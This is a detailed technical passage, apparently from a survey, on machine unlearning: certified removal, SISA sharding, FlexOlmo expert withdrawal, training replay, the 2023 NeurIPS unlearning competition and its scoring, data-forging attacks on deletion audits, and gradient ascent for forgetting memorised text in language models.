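Guo and colleagues' error budget eventually runs out. In 2020, Neel and colleagues proposed a method that avoids this for convex losses, because the gradient steps for each deletion also shrink the errors left by earlier ones. They called an unlearning algorithm "strong" if, as Mercuri and colleagues put it, the time per deletion grows at most logarithmically with the number of deletions, while accuracy stays within a fixed limit. Gupta and colleagues (2021) then addressed deletion requests that depend on what the published model revealed, a case that Ginart and colleagues had excluded by assumption.

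Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, asked how many records a model can lose before it gets noticeably worse on new data. For convex losses with $n$ records and $d$ parameters, they proved that unlearning can handle on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$ deletions, while differential privacy in general guarantees only $n/d^{1/2}$. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 10,000 parameters could lose a tenth of its data instead of a hundredth.

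In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish certifying each published model separately from certifying the whole series, since someone who collects every version can combine small traces. If the owner may keep a hidden copy without noise as the starting point for the next deletion, one Newton step per deletion is enough to certify each model and two are enough for the series. An owner who keeps only the noisy published version needs two steps for each model and three for the series.

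These results assume a convex loss, normally distributed features and deletion requests that don't depend on earlier models. For the strictest case, Shang and colleagues deleted 300 of 1,200 records one at a time from a logistic regression, and repeated the test ten times. Of the 3,000 deletions, 14 needed extra work after the third step. The method used about 125 times less computation than ordinary gradient descent.

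### Certificates for neural networks

Newton steps are poorly suited to neural networks. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The loss also isn't convex, so the Hessian may have no inverse, or the step may move in the wrong direction.

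Zhang and colleagues got around both problems in 2024. They estimated the step from samples of the data without storing the matrix, and added a constant λ to the matrix's diagonal, which makes the step shorter and safer. On three image data sets, their method was over ten times faster than retraining. But the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the size of the noise depends on how sharply the loss can curve, which nobody can calculate for a real network. They treated those values as adjustable settings instead, and acknowledge that this makes the stated certification level imprecise.

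The step also seems to have had little effect in their measurements. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the original network scored 88.0% on the forget set, the unlearned network 87.8% and the retrained network 82.7%, although scores varied by several points between runs. When they raised λ from 10 to 10,000, which makes the step far smaller, the distance from the retrained model stayed at 26.2, whereas shrinking a useful step should have visibly changed it.

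The proved bound on the same distance was 43.8 at best. With that bound, the paper's formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 190 in every parameter to reach an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.0001. No ordinary network could work with that much noise, but the paper's network worked almost as well as before, so its actual guarantee was probably much looser.

Koloskova and colleagues removed the need for any assumption about the loss. Their method first shrinks the parameter vector to a maximum length if necessary, then fine-tunes on the retain set with noise in every step:

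$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \left( \text{clip}(g_t) + \lambda \theta_t \right) + \xi_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, "clip" limits its length, $\lambda \theta_t$ pulls the parameters towards zero and $\xi_t$ is the noise. The method works because enough noisy steps, fewer than 100 in the experiments, make a run that starts from the original model nearly indistinguishable from one that starts from a retrained model. The first limit keeps the two starting points within a known distance, and clipping limits how much further apart each step can push the runs. After the noisy steps, the owner fine-tunes the model without noise to repair it.

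They tested this with a tenth of the data as the forget set, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, a network with 20,000 parameters took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining. Reaching 50% took 23 passes, compared with 30. Unlearning saved fewer passes when they used a larger network pretrained on public images and unlearned only its last few layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reaching 60% took 32 passes, compared with 34. A differentially private version never got above 20%, even with an ε of 50.

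The certificate compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, not with an ordinary retrained model. A method that replaced all the parameters with random numbers would also pass, with an ε of zero. The guarantee therefore covers forgetting alone, and only experiments can show whether the model still performs well.

Larger networks do badly on that test. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to a small image transformer. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The method adds noise to every parameter, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For the same noise per parameter, it is about 15 times longer in a network with 4.36 million parameters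 than in one with 20,000.

Dolgova and Stich also argue that a method with such a guarantee can't be both accurate and much faster than retraining. The guarantee holds for any starting model, including one with random parameters, so a procedure that turns a trained network into a good one in a few steps must do almost as well from a random start, which would make it a faster way to train from scratch. The argument applies to methods that fix the number of steps without looking at the starting model. It also casts doubt on the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured, because a random network put through the same noise and fine-tuning should have reached 40% about as quickly as theirs did. Some of those savings may come from comparing their method with an unnecessarily slow way of retraining.

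Their own version adds noise to one block of parameters at a time, and replaces the worst-case distance between the two starting points with a realistic estimate. Forgetting one class of CIFAR-10 took 0.85 minutes instead of 46, and accuracy was 83.4%, against 86.1% for retraining. But they made the estimate by training ten pairs of models, with and without some of the data. An owner would have to complete those 20 training runs before the first deletion, and repeat them if the kind of request changed substantially. If the estimate is too low, the stated ε is too low too.

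According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), most practical unlearning methods for language models rely on gradients from the forget set, while certified methods typically need further information or place conditions on the original training.

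## Sharded training: retraining only part of the model, 2019

Certified removal works best with convex losses, which deep networks don't have. In December 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues posted a method called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It suits deep networks because it retrains from scratch only the part of the model that learned from the deleted record, rather than correcting the existing parameters.

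### Shards, slices and votes

One of their test data sets has 250,000 records of what shoppers bought, and the task is to sort the shoppers into two classes. Ordinary training would fit one network to all the records. With the settings that Bourtoule and colleagues used for their main results, SISA works like this:

1. Divide the records at random into 20 shards of 12,500.
2. Divide each shard into 50 slices of 250.
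3. Train a separate network on each shard. Start with the first slice and save the parameters, then add the second slice, continue training on both and save again, until the network has trained on all 50.
4. To classify a new shopper, run all 20 networks and take a majority vote.

Suppose someone whose record is in slice 31 of one shard asks for deletion. The owner deletes the record, loads the parameters saved after slice 30 and repeats the remaining 20 stages of training for that shard's network. The other 19 networks don't change, because the networks exchange nothing during training.

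This is exact unlearning, because the result has the same distribution as if the owner had run the whole procedure without the record. But the guarantee only covers the comparison with another set of 20 voting networks. A single network trained on all the data may still be more accurate.

Bourtoule and colleagues kept the vote simple so that it wouldn't need unlearning too. They considered training another model to weight each network's vote, but it improved results only modestly and would have learned from the same records.

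### The cost of one deletion

A deletion affects one shard out of $S$, so without slices, retraining takes $1/S$ of the computation of full training. Slicing reduces this further. If a shard has three slices and each stage makes the same number of passes through its data, the stages take 1, 2 and 3 units of computation, or 6 in total. Deleting a record from the first slice means repeating all 6 units, while the second slice requires 5 and the third requires 3. The average is 14/3 units, or 7/9 of the shard's training.

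With $R$ slices, a deletion from slice $r$ saves the first $r-1$ stages, so the share of the training to repeat is

$$1 - \frac{r(r-1)}{R(R+1)}$$

and its average over all slices is

$$\frac{2R+1}{3R}$$

With 50 slices this comes to 67.3%, and no number of slices can bring it below two thirds. Slicing therefore makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, while 20 shards make it 20 times faster. Using 50 slices and 20 shards together reduces the retraining needed for one deletion to 0.673/20, or about 3.4% of full training.

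Slicing also requires the owner to store 1,000 sets of parameters, though Bourtoule and colleagues point out that disk space is cheap compared with processor time.

### Many requests at once

An owner may prefer to collect requests and handle them together. Eight random requests can fall in the same shard, but they usually don't. The expected number of shards they hit is

$$20\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^8\right) \approx 6.7$$

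If each of those shards had only one request, retraining would amount to 6.7 × 0.673/20, or about 23%, of full training, which is 4.4 times faster than retraining everything once. Some shards get two or more requests, and retraining them has to restart from the earliest affected slice, which lowers the estimated speed-up to about 4.2. Bourtoule and colleagues report a speed-up of 4.63.

The same calculation is roughly right for the paper's other two main tests, on images of house numbers (SVHN) and on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs.

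| Data set | Requests | Shards hit (expected) | Estimated speed-up | Reported speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 6.7 | 4.2× | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 12.1 | 2.2× | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.4× | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The close match is less impressive than it looks because the estimates and most of the measurements are based on the same count, the number of examples that a network has to train on again. Bourtoule and colleagues used this count to measure time after checking that training time grows in proportion to it.

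The speed-ups also depend on the baseline, which here is a single full retraining for the whole batch. An owner who has to act on each request immediately would need eight full retrainings. Eight separate SISA deletions take about 27% as long as one full retraining, so SISA is about 30 times faster for that owner. Collecting requests into a batch greatly reduces the time full retraining takes per request but hardly changes the time SISA takes.

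The savings from sharding disappear as deletion requests accumulate. Sixty requests affect 95% of the 20 shards, and with about three requests in each, the earliest affected slice, where retraining must start, is usually near the beginning. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit of sharding's usefulness at about three requests per shard.

They expected real requests to stay within this limit. Their tests deleted 0.003% of each data set, and they inferred from Google's figures on delisted links that the real rate is closer to one in a million. But the speed-up depends on the number of requests per shard, not on their share of the data. At a rate of one in a million, a data set of a billion records would receive 1,000 requests, or 50 for each of 20 shards. A data set that large could be split into 2,000 shards and still have half a million records in each, but then every prediction would require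 2,000 networks.

An owner who knows which people are most likely to ask for deletion can group their records in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, where people in one country were ten times as likely to ask as people in the largest country. Grouping records by likelihood of deletion reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy on the house numbers by about one point. They also warned that the grouping could be unfair, because people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw, and their data would be confined to a few of the networks.

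### Too few examples per network

A single network trained on all the ImageNet photographs had a top-5 accuracy of 92.87%, meaning that the right class was among its five best guesses 92.87% of the time. Splitting the photographs among 20 networks lowered accuracy by 19.45 points, probably mostly because each network had so few examples of each class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each network learned from only about 64 photographs per class, while the shopping networks had over 6,000 records per class. Averaging the networks' confidence scores, instead of counting one vote each, recovered 4.37 points on average.

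Bourtoule and colleagues say that transfer learning, which starts from an already trained network, can reduce the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points. They tested this on the 60,000 small photographs of CIFAR-100, not on ImageNet, using a network already trained on ImageNet. With ten shards, top-5 accuracy fell by less than 1 point and ordinary accuracy by about 4. The guarantee then covers only the CIFAR-100 photographs. As with the pretrained features in certified removal, the method doesn't remove the influence of any ImageNet picture.

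On simple tasks, the training data can be split into many more than 20 shards. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) uses SISA as a baseline and increases the number of shards from 5 to 200. On records of forest cover, this cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.026, while accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 70.6%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%.

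Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, had worse results with just two shards. They wanted to delete whole classes of photographs, so they trained each network on half of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 67.2%. Adding a network that decides which of the two should handle each picture helped raise it to 73.1%. They call the method exact, but this extra network learned from pictures in every class and they don't retrain it after a deletion, so the deleted pictures still influence it. Bourtoule and colleagues avoided this by using a simple vote.

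### Privacy as the only motive

Cao and Yang had wanted systems to forget for privacy, security and usability, but Bourtoule and colleagues defined unlearning by privacy alone and set aside the repair of poisoned models. Their definition sets the same standard as Ginart and colleagues' and assumes an honest company whose users can revoke access to their data.

The method suits this narrower problem because privacy requests are likely to be few and scattered. Cao and Yang's poisoned malware detector, by contrast, had over 12,000 bad examples. If these had been spread at random, every shard would have contained many of them, and SISA would have saved almost no retraining.

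Under this definition, a correct implementation guarantees forgetting, so the experiments measured speed and accuracy but did not test whether the networks had forgotten anything. The user still has to trust the company to run the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues suggested that regulators could inspect the code, which is more practical than looking for a trace of one record in the parameters.

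### Language models whose data owners can withdraw

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says that methods like SISA are "rarely practical" for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and much more storage. Splitting the text also leaves less data for each model. Twenty language models each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably all be poor, and producing each word would require running all twenty.

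Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, found a compromise, which is to share most of the training and isolate only the data that someone might want back. Their model, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a mixture of experts. In each layer of such a model, several small networks called experts work side by side, and a router chooses which of them process each piece of text. The layer's output is

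$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \, M_i(x)$$

where $M_i$ is an expert, $r(x)$ gives each expert a score for the input $x$, and the sum covers the $k$ experts with the highest scores.

Training starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of web text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second set of experts, and trains only those experts and their part of the router on private data. The public model stays fixed so experts trained separately can work together. The owners share their trained experts but not their data. An owner can withdraw by having their experts and the experts' row of the router deleted, which requires no retraining.

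Shi and colleagues tried this with seven data sets that stood in for private ones, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. In a smaller version with four data sets, the separately trained experts scored 47.8. Ordinary joint training scored 46.3 with the same computation, and 51.5 with about twice as much, which let it use all the data.

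Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees the complete removal of its data. This seems right for the basic version, but they also describe an optional last step that tunes all the router's rows together on public text resembling the private data. If an expert is withdrawn after this step, the remaining rows might retain a slight trace of it because they were tuned while it was present. Skipping the step avoids the problem but lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

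An expert can leak its training data while it is still in the model. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, it reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. The mathematics model on its own reproduced 1.6%, and a public model that had never trained on them reproduced 0.1%. Withdrawing an expert also does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

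The bigger limitation is that only whole data sets can be deleted without retraining. A newspaper can withdraw its archive, but a person mentioned in one article can't get that article removed unless someone retrains the news expert, which originally took 50 billion tokens. Removing one page of the public web text exactly would require retraining the public model and every expert, because all the experts were trained around that model.

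Full-size experts also use a lot of memory. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a Danish project adopted the design because hospitals, universities and public bodies have Danish text they can't share. Its version, described in *FlexMoRE* (2026), replaces most of the experts with much smaller approximations. The best configuration did better than full-size experts while using less than a third as many parameters.

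Later training stages are harder to isolate. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and found that keeping the shared layers fixed throughout made the experts much worse. They let those layers change during reinforcement learning, then averaged them across the experts. They wanted to update one skill at a time, not to delete data. Removing an expert would no longer be enough to delete its data, which would also have affected the averaged layers. The owner would have to average the remaining versions again and retrain the router, which is still much less work than starting over.

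### Replaying the training run

Another approach keeps a single model and makes its training run repeatable. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the examples used at each training step, along with the random seeds and step sizes, and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training. To delete examples, the system loads a checkpoint from before any of them appeared and repeats the rest of the run, replacing each deleted example with a dummy that contributes nothing to the loss.

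The largest test used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. After 1,013 of the 20,256 examples were deleted, the replay matched a separate run without them in every parameter. This result is exact in a narrower sense than usual because the replay reproduces one specified run. Training on the remaining examples in newly packed batches would be just as legitimate, but it produced different parameters in a smaller model.

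The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. With one random deletion in a single pass through the data, the system has to repeat half the run on average. With $m$ deletions, the earliest is on average about $1/(m+1)$ of the way through, so 20 deletions mean repeating about 95% of the run. This is like SISA with slices but only one shard, and it has the same weakness without the 20-fold saving. It does better when the deleted examples all came late in the run. In one such test on the smaller model, it repeated 41% of the steps.

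Abdullah X also started from a Pythia model that had finished its main training, so the experiment could delete only what the model had learned in the extra 53 minutes, not in the 143,000 steps before. Replaying those steps would require a suitable log from the start, the same hardware and software, and nearly as much computation as the original training.

### Estimating the change from an old checkpoint

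Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old checkpoint without repeating the run. They take one from before the model saw the unwanted data, train it on that data alone and record how the parameters change. Then they subtract a multiple of this change from the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha \, (\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the checkpoint, $\theta_1$ is the checkpoint after training on the forget set, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. They can also add a similar term for a sample of the data to keep.

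The method is approximate because it doesn't account for how the unwanted data changed the later steps. In the one-parameter model that moved halfway to 8 and then halfway to 12, subtracting the whole first step gave 4 instead of the correct 6. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 would give the correct answer, but the method provides no way to find that value without retraining.

It can still work well. In one test, Rezaei and colleagues trained a language model on false statements about well-known people and other subjects, which reduced its accuracy on questions about them from 49.8% to 37.6%. Using the checkpoint from just before this training raised accuracy to 47.8%. Using one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier raised it to 45.7%, perhaps because false statements change a model in a distinctive way.

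On a test with fictional authors, the results were further from those of retraining. The model usually stopped giving the true answers about the authors it was supposed to forget. But only 42% of the time were its answers closer to the retrained model's than to the true answers or other false ones, compared with 30% for the best competing method. With the oldest checkpoint, the rate fell from 42% to 31%, and the model also forgot more about the authors it was supposed to remember.

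## Approximate unlearning for deep networks and the 2023 competition

Sharding and replay help only if the model's owner planned for deletion before training, and certificates work poorly on large networks. For networks already trained in the ordinary way, most researchers therefore gave up on proving that an unlearned network resembles a retrained one and tried to measure how closely it does.

### Adding noise where the retained data can spare it

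*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) proposed an early approximate unlearning method for deep networks. The method aimed to stop an attacker who could examine all of a network's weights from learning more about the forget set than a network retrained without that data would reveal. It had to balance this aim against accuracy on the retain set.

They first derived a correction similar to the Newton step in certified removal. For deep networks, the only approximation they could afford was too crude for that step, so they left it out and just added noise to each weight:

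$$w_j' = w_j + \left(\frac{\lambda \sigma_h^2}{F_j}\right)^{1/4} n_j$$

Here $n_j$ is a random number from a normal distribution, $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting and accuracy, and $\sigma_h$ allows for errors in the approximation. $F_j$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on the retain set respond to a small change in that weight. Suppose the forget set contains every handwritten 5. A weight that helps only with 5s has little effect on predictions for the other digits, so its $F_j$ is small and it gets a lot of noise. If its $F_j$ is 10,000 times smaller than another weight's, it gets ten times as much noise.

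Without the correction step, the method depends on the original and retrained networks already being close. Golatkar and colleagues therefore started from networks pretrained on similar images. The table gives error rates after they tried to remove 100 images of one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Error on forgotten images | Error on retained images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
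| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained | 19.3% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Fisher noise | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 0% | 0% | 13.4% |

The target error on the forgotten images is the retrained network's 19.3%, not 100%. Fisher noise came close to this target but also damaged the network's other abilities. On photographs of ten celebrities, it removed too little, leaving an error of 8.0% on the forgotten images, compared with 15.3% after retraining.

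Error rates were misleading when the forget set was a whole class. After gradient ascent, a network got every forgotten image wrong and every retained image right, just as a retrained network did. Golatkar and colleagues then trained each network on the forgotten images again and timed how long it took to relearn them. The network that had undergone gradient ascent relearned them very quickly, which suggests that most of the information was still in its weights. A network with Fisher noise added took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the images.

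Golatkar and colleagues also tried training the network on random labels for the forget set. This left it so uncertain about the forgotten images that an attacker could have picked them out more easily than before. The researchers called this the Streisand effect.

Their method gives only a very loose upper bound on the information left in the weights. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the bound was about 33,400 nats. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.69 nats of information, so an attacker could in theory still learn the answers to tens of thousands of such questions. Many later methods for deep networks have no bound.

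### A competition to forget faces

By 2023 there were many approximate methods but no agreed way to compare them. The organisers of a competition for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, wrote in their description of it that the lack of a standard test had held the field back. They believed theirs was the first competition on unlearning. Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* says the competition aimed to compare methods on equal terms and encourage new ones.

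The competition ran from 11 September to 30 November 2023 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. It attracted 1,121 teams, with 1,338 people from 72 countries, according to the organisers' analysis, *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024).

In the competition's scenario, a network had learned to estimate people's ages from photographs, and some of those people then asked for their data to be deleted. The network, a fairly small image classifier called ResNet-18, sorted faces from the CASIA-SURF data set into ten age groups and was right 96.4% of the time on new photographs. The forget set was about 2% of the training images, and no one had photographs in both it and the retain set.

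Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs, the networks or some details of the scoring, which made it harder to tailor a method to the test. The organisers ran each entry 512 times on the same trained network, with a limit of eight hours for all the runs, or about 56 seconds each. Retraining the network took roughly five times as long, or about five minutes. Nobody needs approximate unlearning for a network that small, but testing with hundreds of retrained networks would take far too much computation if each one were large.

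### Scoring 512 networks against 512 others

The organisers also retrained 512 networks without the forget set. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded how confident every network was in the right age group. This gave 512 numbers from the unlearned networks and 512 from the retrained ones. After perfect unlearning, both sets would have the same distribution.

They then searched for the rule that best told the two kinds of network apart. Some rules had a single cut-off, with a guess of "unlearned" on one side and "retrained" on the other. Others had two cut-offs and made one guess for numbers between them and the other guess for the rest. If a rule mistakes a share $a$ of the unlearned networks for retrained ones, and a share $b$ of the retrained networks for unlearned ones, it gives the estimate

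$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}$$

This is an estimate of the ε in certified removal, with δ again a small allowance. If $a$ is 10%, $b$ is 20% and δ is negligible, the estimate is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. The true value could be higher, because the estimate covers only the rules that the organisers tried, whereas a certificate limits ε for every possible test.

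The organisers took each photograph's ε from the most successful rule. A photograph received the most points if its ε was below 0.5, and every further 0.5 halved the points, so an ε of 2.1 received a sixteenth of the maximum. The organisers averaged the points over the forget set to get a forgetting score. They multiplied this score by the unlearned networks' accuracy on the retain set and by their accuracy on new photographs, each as a fraction of the retrained networks' accuracy.

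Liu gives approximate final scores of 0.19 for retraining, 0.12 for the winner and 0.06 for the organisers' baseline. Liu describes the baseline as gradient ascent, but the organisers say it was one round of fine-tuning on the retain set. Even retraining scored far below the maximum, probably because the search tests so many rules that one of them will separate any two groups of 512 networks by chance. If four networks from one group and one from the other fall beyond a cut-off, the estimate is ln 4, or about 1.4.

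The score depends only on the networks' confidence in the right answer, so it doesn't reflect information that remains in the weights without affecting that confidence. Averaging can also hide failures, and a person who asks for deletion may care more about the worst case than the average. When the organisers later compared twelve methods, they found a few photographs whose ε was near the highest measurable value, about 6, with every method. They had considered scoring each method by its worst photograph, but this made the methods hard to distinguish.

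### Erase, then repair

Most of the leading entries first damaged the network to erase the forget set's influence, then repaired it by training on the retain set.

The winning team, Fanchuan, began by pushing the network's predictions for photographs in the forget set towards equal probabilities for all ten age groups. It then ran eight rounds, each with a step that contrasted those photographs with retained ones, followed by ordinary training on the retain set. The second-place team, from Kookmin University, reset 30% of the weights in the network's image-filtering layers. It chose the weights with the smallest gradients, calculated from both the forget set and the retain set.

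Seif Eddine Achour, who placed third, added random noise to all the weights in those layers and then trained the network on the retain set. This resembles Golatkar and colleagues' method without the Fisher information. The noise could be cruder because the later training repaired much of the damage.

Sebastian Oleszko's fourth-place entry reset 99% of the weights in most of the network, keeping only the largest, and then retrained the network on the retain set. This is close to retraining from scratch. In the organisers' later tests, the entry had the best forgetting score but lost the most points for accuracy.

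### The organisers' verdict

Triantafillou and colleagues tested seven of the top eight entries against five published methods, using larger groups of 1,024 networks. Several entries did better than the published methods. This is only moderate evidence of progress, because the teams had developed their entries to do well on this score. The organisers acknowledged that advantage and tried to reduce it by tuning the published methods on the same score.

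They also examined their shortcut of starting all 512 runs from one trained network, which critics thought made the results too dependent on that network. The shortcut underestimated Fanchuan's forgetting, perhaps because a method that adds no noise produces too little variety from a single starting point. The more careful versions of the test all ranked the methods similarly. The most careful one needed 20,480 original networks and 20,480 retrained ones.

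The most common test in earlier papers required much less computation and compared the unlearned and retrained networks' accuracy on the forget set. The retrained networks averaged 85.6%. But several methods with similar accuracy had very different forgetting scores, so accuracy was a poor substitute for the full test.

Success on faces didn't always carry over to other data. When the organisers tried the methods on handwritten letters and digits, Oleszko's was by far the best without any new tuning. The organisers couldn't find good settings for Fanchuan's in a small search. Random relabelling, a published method, beat some of the top entries after light tuning.

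An owner who had to train thousands of networks to check each deletion would do better to retrain once. Approximate unlearning therefore saves work only if a method that has passed the test once will also work on other data, and the handwriting results suggest that owners can't assume that it will.

### Why a finished model can't prove deletion

All these tests assume that the person running them is honest. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a model owner who wants to skip unlearning and deceive an auditor. It concludes that neither the finished model nor a record of its training is enough to prove that the owner deleted anything.

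Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples. Suppose a batch contained two examples with gradients of 2 and 6, which average 4. Two other examples with gradients of 3 and 5 have the same average. If the model's owner has to delete the example with the gradient of 6, they can leave the model unchanged and claim that the batch contained the other two. Doing this at every step that used the deleted example, which Thudi and colleagues call forging, can produce a training record that never includes the example but ends with the same parameters.

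An exact match is unlikely because real gradients have so many dimensions. But an auditor who repeats the steps has to accept small differences, because computers round numbers differently. To test how closely a forgery could match the original, Thudi and colleagues used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew many random batches from the remaining images and kept the one that best reproduced the original step. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting parameters differed from the originals by about a millionth. Even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the difference stayed below one ten-thousandth.

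They concluded that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that an auditor must check whether the owner carried it out. Their claim that this argument invalidates all existing approximate methods goes too far. The argument shows that one model's parameters can't prove deletion, but comparing many models can still reveal a difference, just as several hundred tosses can usually distinguish a loaded coin from a fair one when a single toss can't. The competition's 512 runs show whether a method produces each kind of result about as often as retraining does.

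Thudi and colleagues argue that an owner could choose the batches so that even the distributions match. This is a danger when the owner controls the comparison, but the competition's organisers trained the comparison networks themselves. Statistical tests can therefore help a developer find out whether a method works, but a regulator can't use them to check whether a company applied the method to the model it is using.

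Forging may also be easier to detect than it first appeared. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors left by existing forgeries were often orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that, under certain assumptions, very few possible data points have gradients close to that of a given point. They argue that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical checks could expose.

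An auditor would need the training record or the data to make either check, so Thudi and colleagues' advice to audit the procedure still holds. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes how to do such an audit with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. The method includes defences against two known forging methods.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

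The competition's scores apply to one small network and one data set, so they are now mostly of historical interest. Its entries and testing method have had more influence. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, cites the solutions of six leading teams. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones and found that gradient ascent only appeared to make networks forget, even when the forget set was just ten random examples. The computing required still limits this kind of test. For a similar comparison, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used 10 original networks and 30 retrained ones for each forget set.

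Many researchers still use simpler membership tests. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), such a test classified 99% of the forgotten images as never having been in the training data, and the paper presents this as evidence that its method removed the information. This evidence is weak because these tests can miss a lot of the information that remains in a model. Triantafillou and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that earlier tests overestimated how well unlearning protected privacy, as shown by a stronger attack with a separate test for each example.

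*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that many leading methods also fail to reproduce how a network retrained without a class misclassifies that class's images. The retrained network tends to assign them to similar classes, so one trained without trucks might label a truck as a car. Tests that check only the network's confidence in the forgotten class miss this difference, but a test that uses the most similar class can detect it.

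*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a new form of Golatkar and colleagues' relearning test. It argues that the usual measure, the number of seconds needed to relearn, gives little insight into how a network recovers the data. It instead measures how much unlearning delays the network's convergence when it trains on the forgotten data again.

Researchers still judge unlearning in image classifiers by comparison with a retrained model. *SUPREME* (2026), a system for comparing unlearning methods, measures how much an unlearned model differs from a retrained one in weights, outputs, accuracy and vulnerability to membership tests. It also measures completeness, as Cao and Yang did in 2015. All these comparisons need at least one retrained model, which is usually too expensive to produce for a large language model.

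## Removing books and personal data from language models, 2022 to 2026

Earlier research had assumed that every deletion request came with a forget set, but someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their home address usually can't say which web pages it came from. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that deletion requests for language models need not identify any training data, because a fact may come from records nobody has traced. From 2022, researchers tried to remove memorised passages, then a series of novels, then everything a model knew about a person. These targets are closer to what people ask for, but it is harder to work out how a model retrained without that information would behave.

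### Gradient ascent on memorised passages

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Jang, Yoon and colleagues started with passages that a model could recite. They wanted to protect privacy after a Korean chatbot called Iruda gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers in 2021.

Their method was gradient ascent. The loss on a passage is

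$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after seeing the tokens before it. Training lowers this loss. To forget a passage, Jang and colleagues changed the parameters in the direction that raises it.

They used two measures to decide when to stop. The first was how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. For the second, they gave the model openings of different lengths and checked how many ten-token runs in its continuation also appeared in the real text. They considered a passage forgotten once both measures had fallen to the average for text the model had never seen.

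In the largest model tested, which had 2.7 billion parameters, forgetting 32 passages at once lowered the share of correct guesses from 93.4% to 31.0%. The model's average accuracy on nine standard tests barely changed, from 52.3% to 51.9%. Forgetting took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining would have. A model with 125 million parameters did much worse, with its average accuracy falling from 43.4% to 39.9% and its score on four dialogue tasks from 9.4 to 2.6.

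This stopping rule can remove more than retraining would. One of the passages was a list of HarperCollins's offices around the world. After unlearning, when given the start of the list, the model could reproduce only about 3% of the rest. But such lists appear at the back of many e-books, so a model retrained without this one copy would probably still know the addresses.

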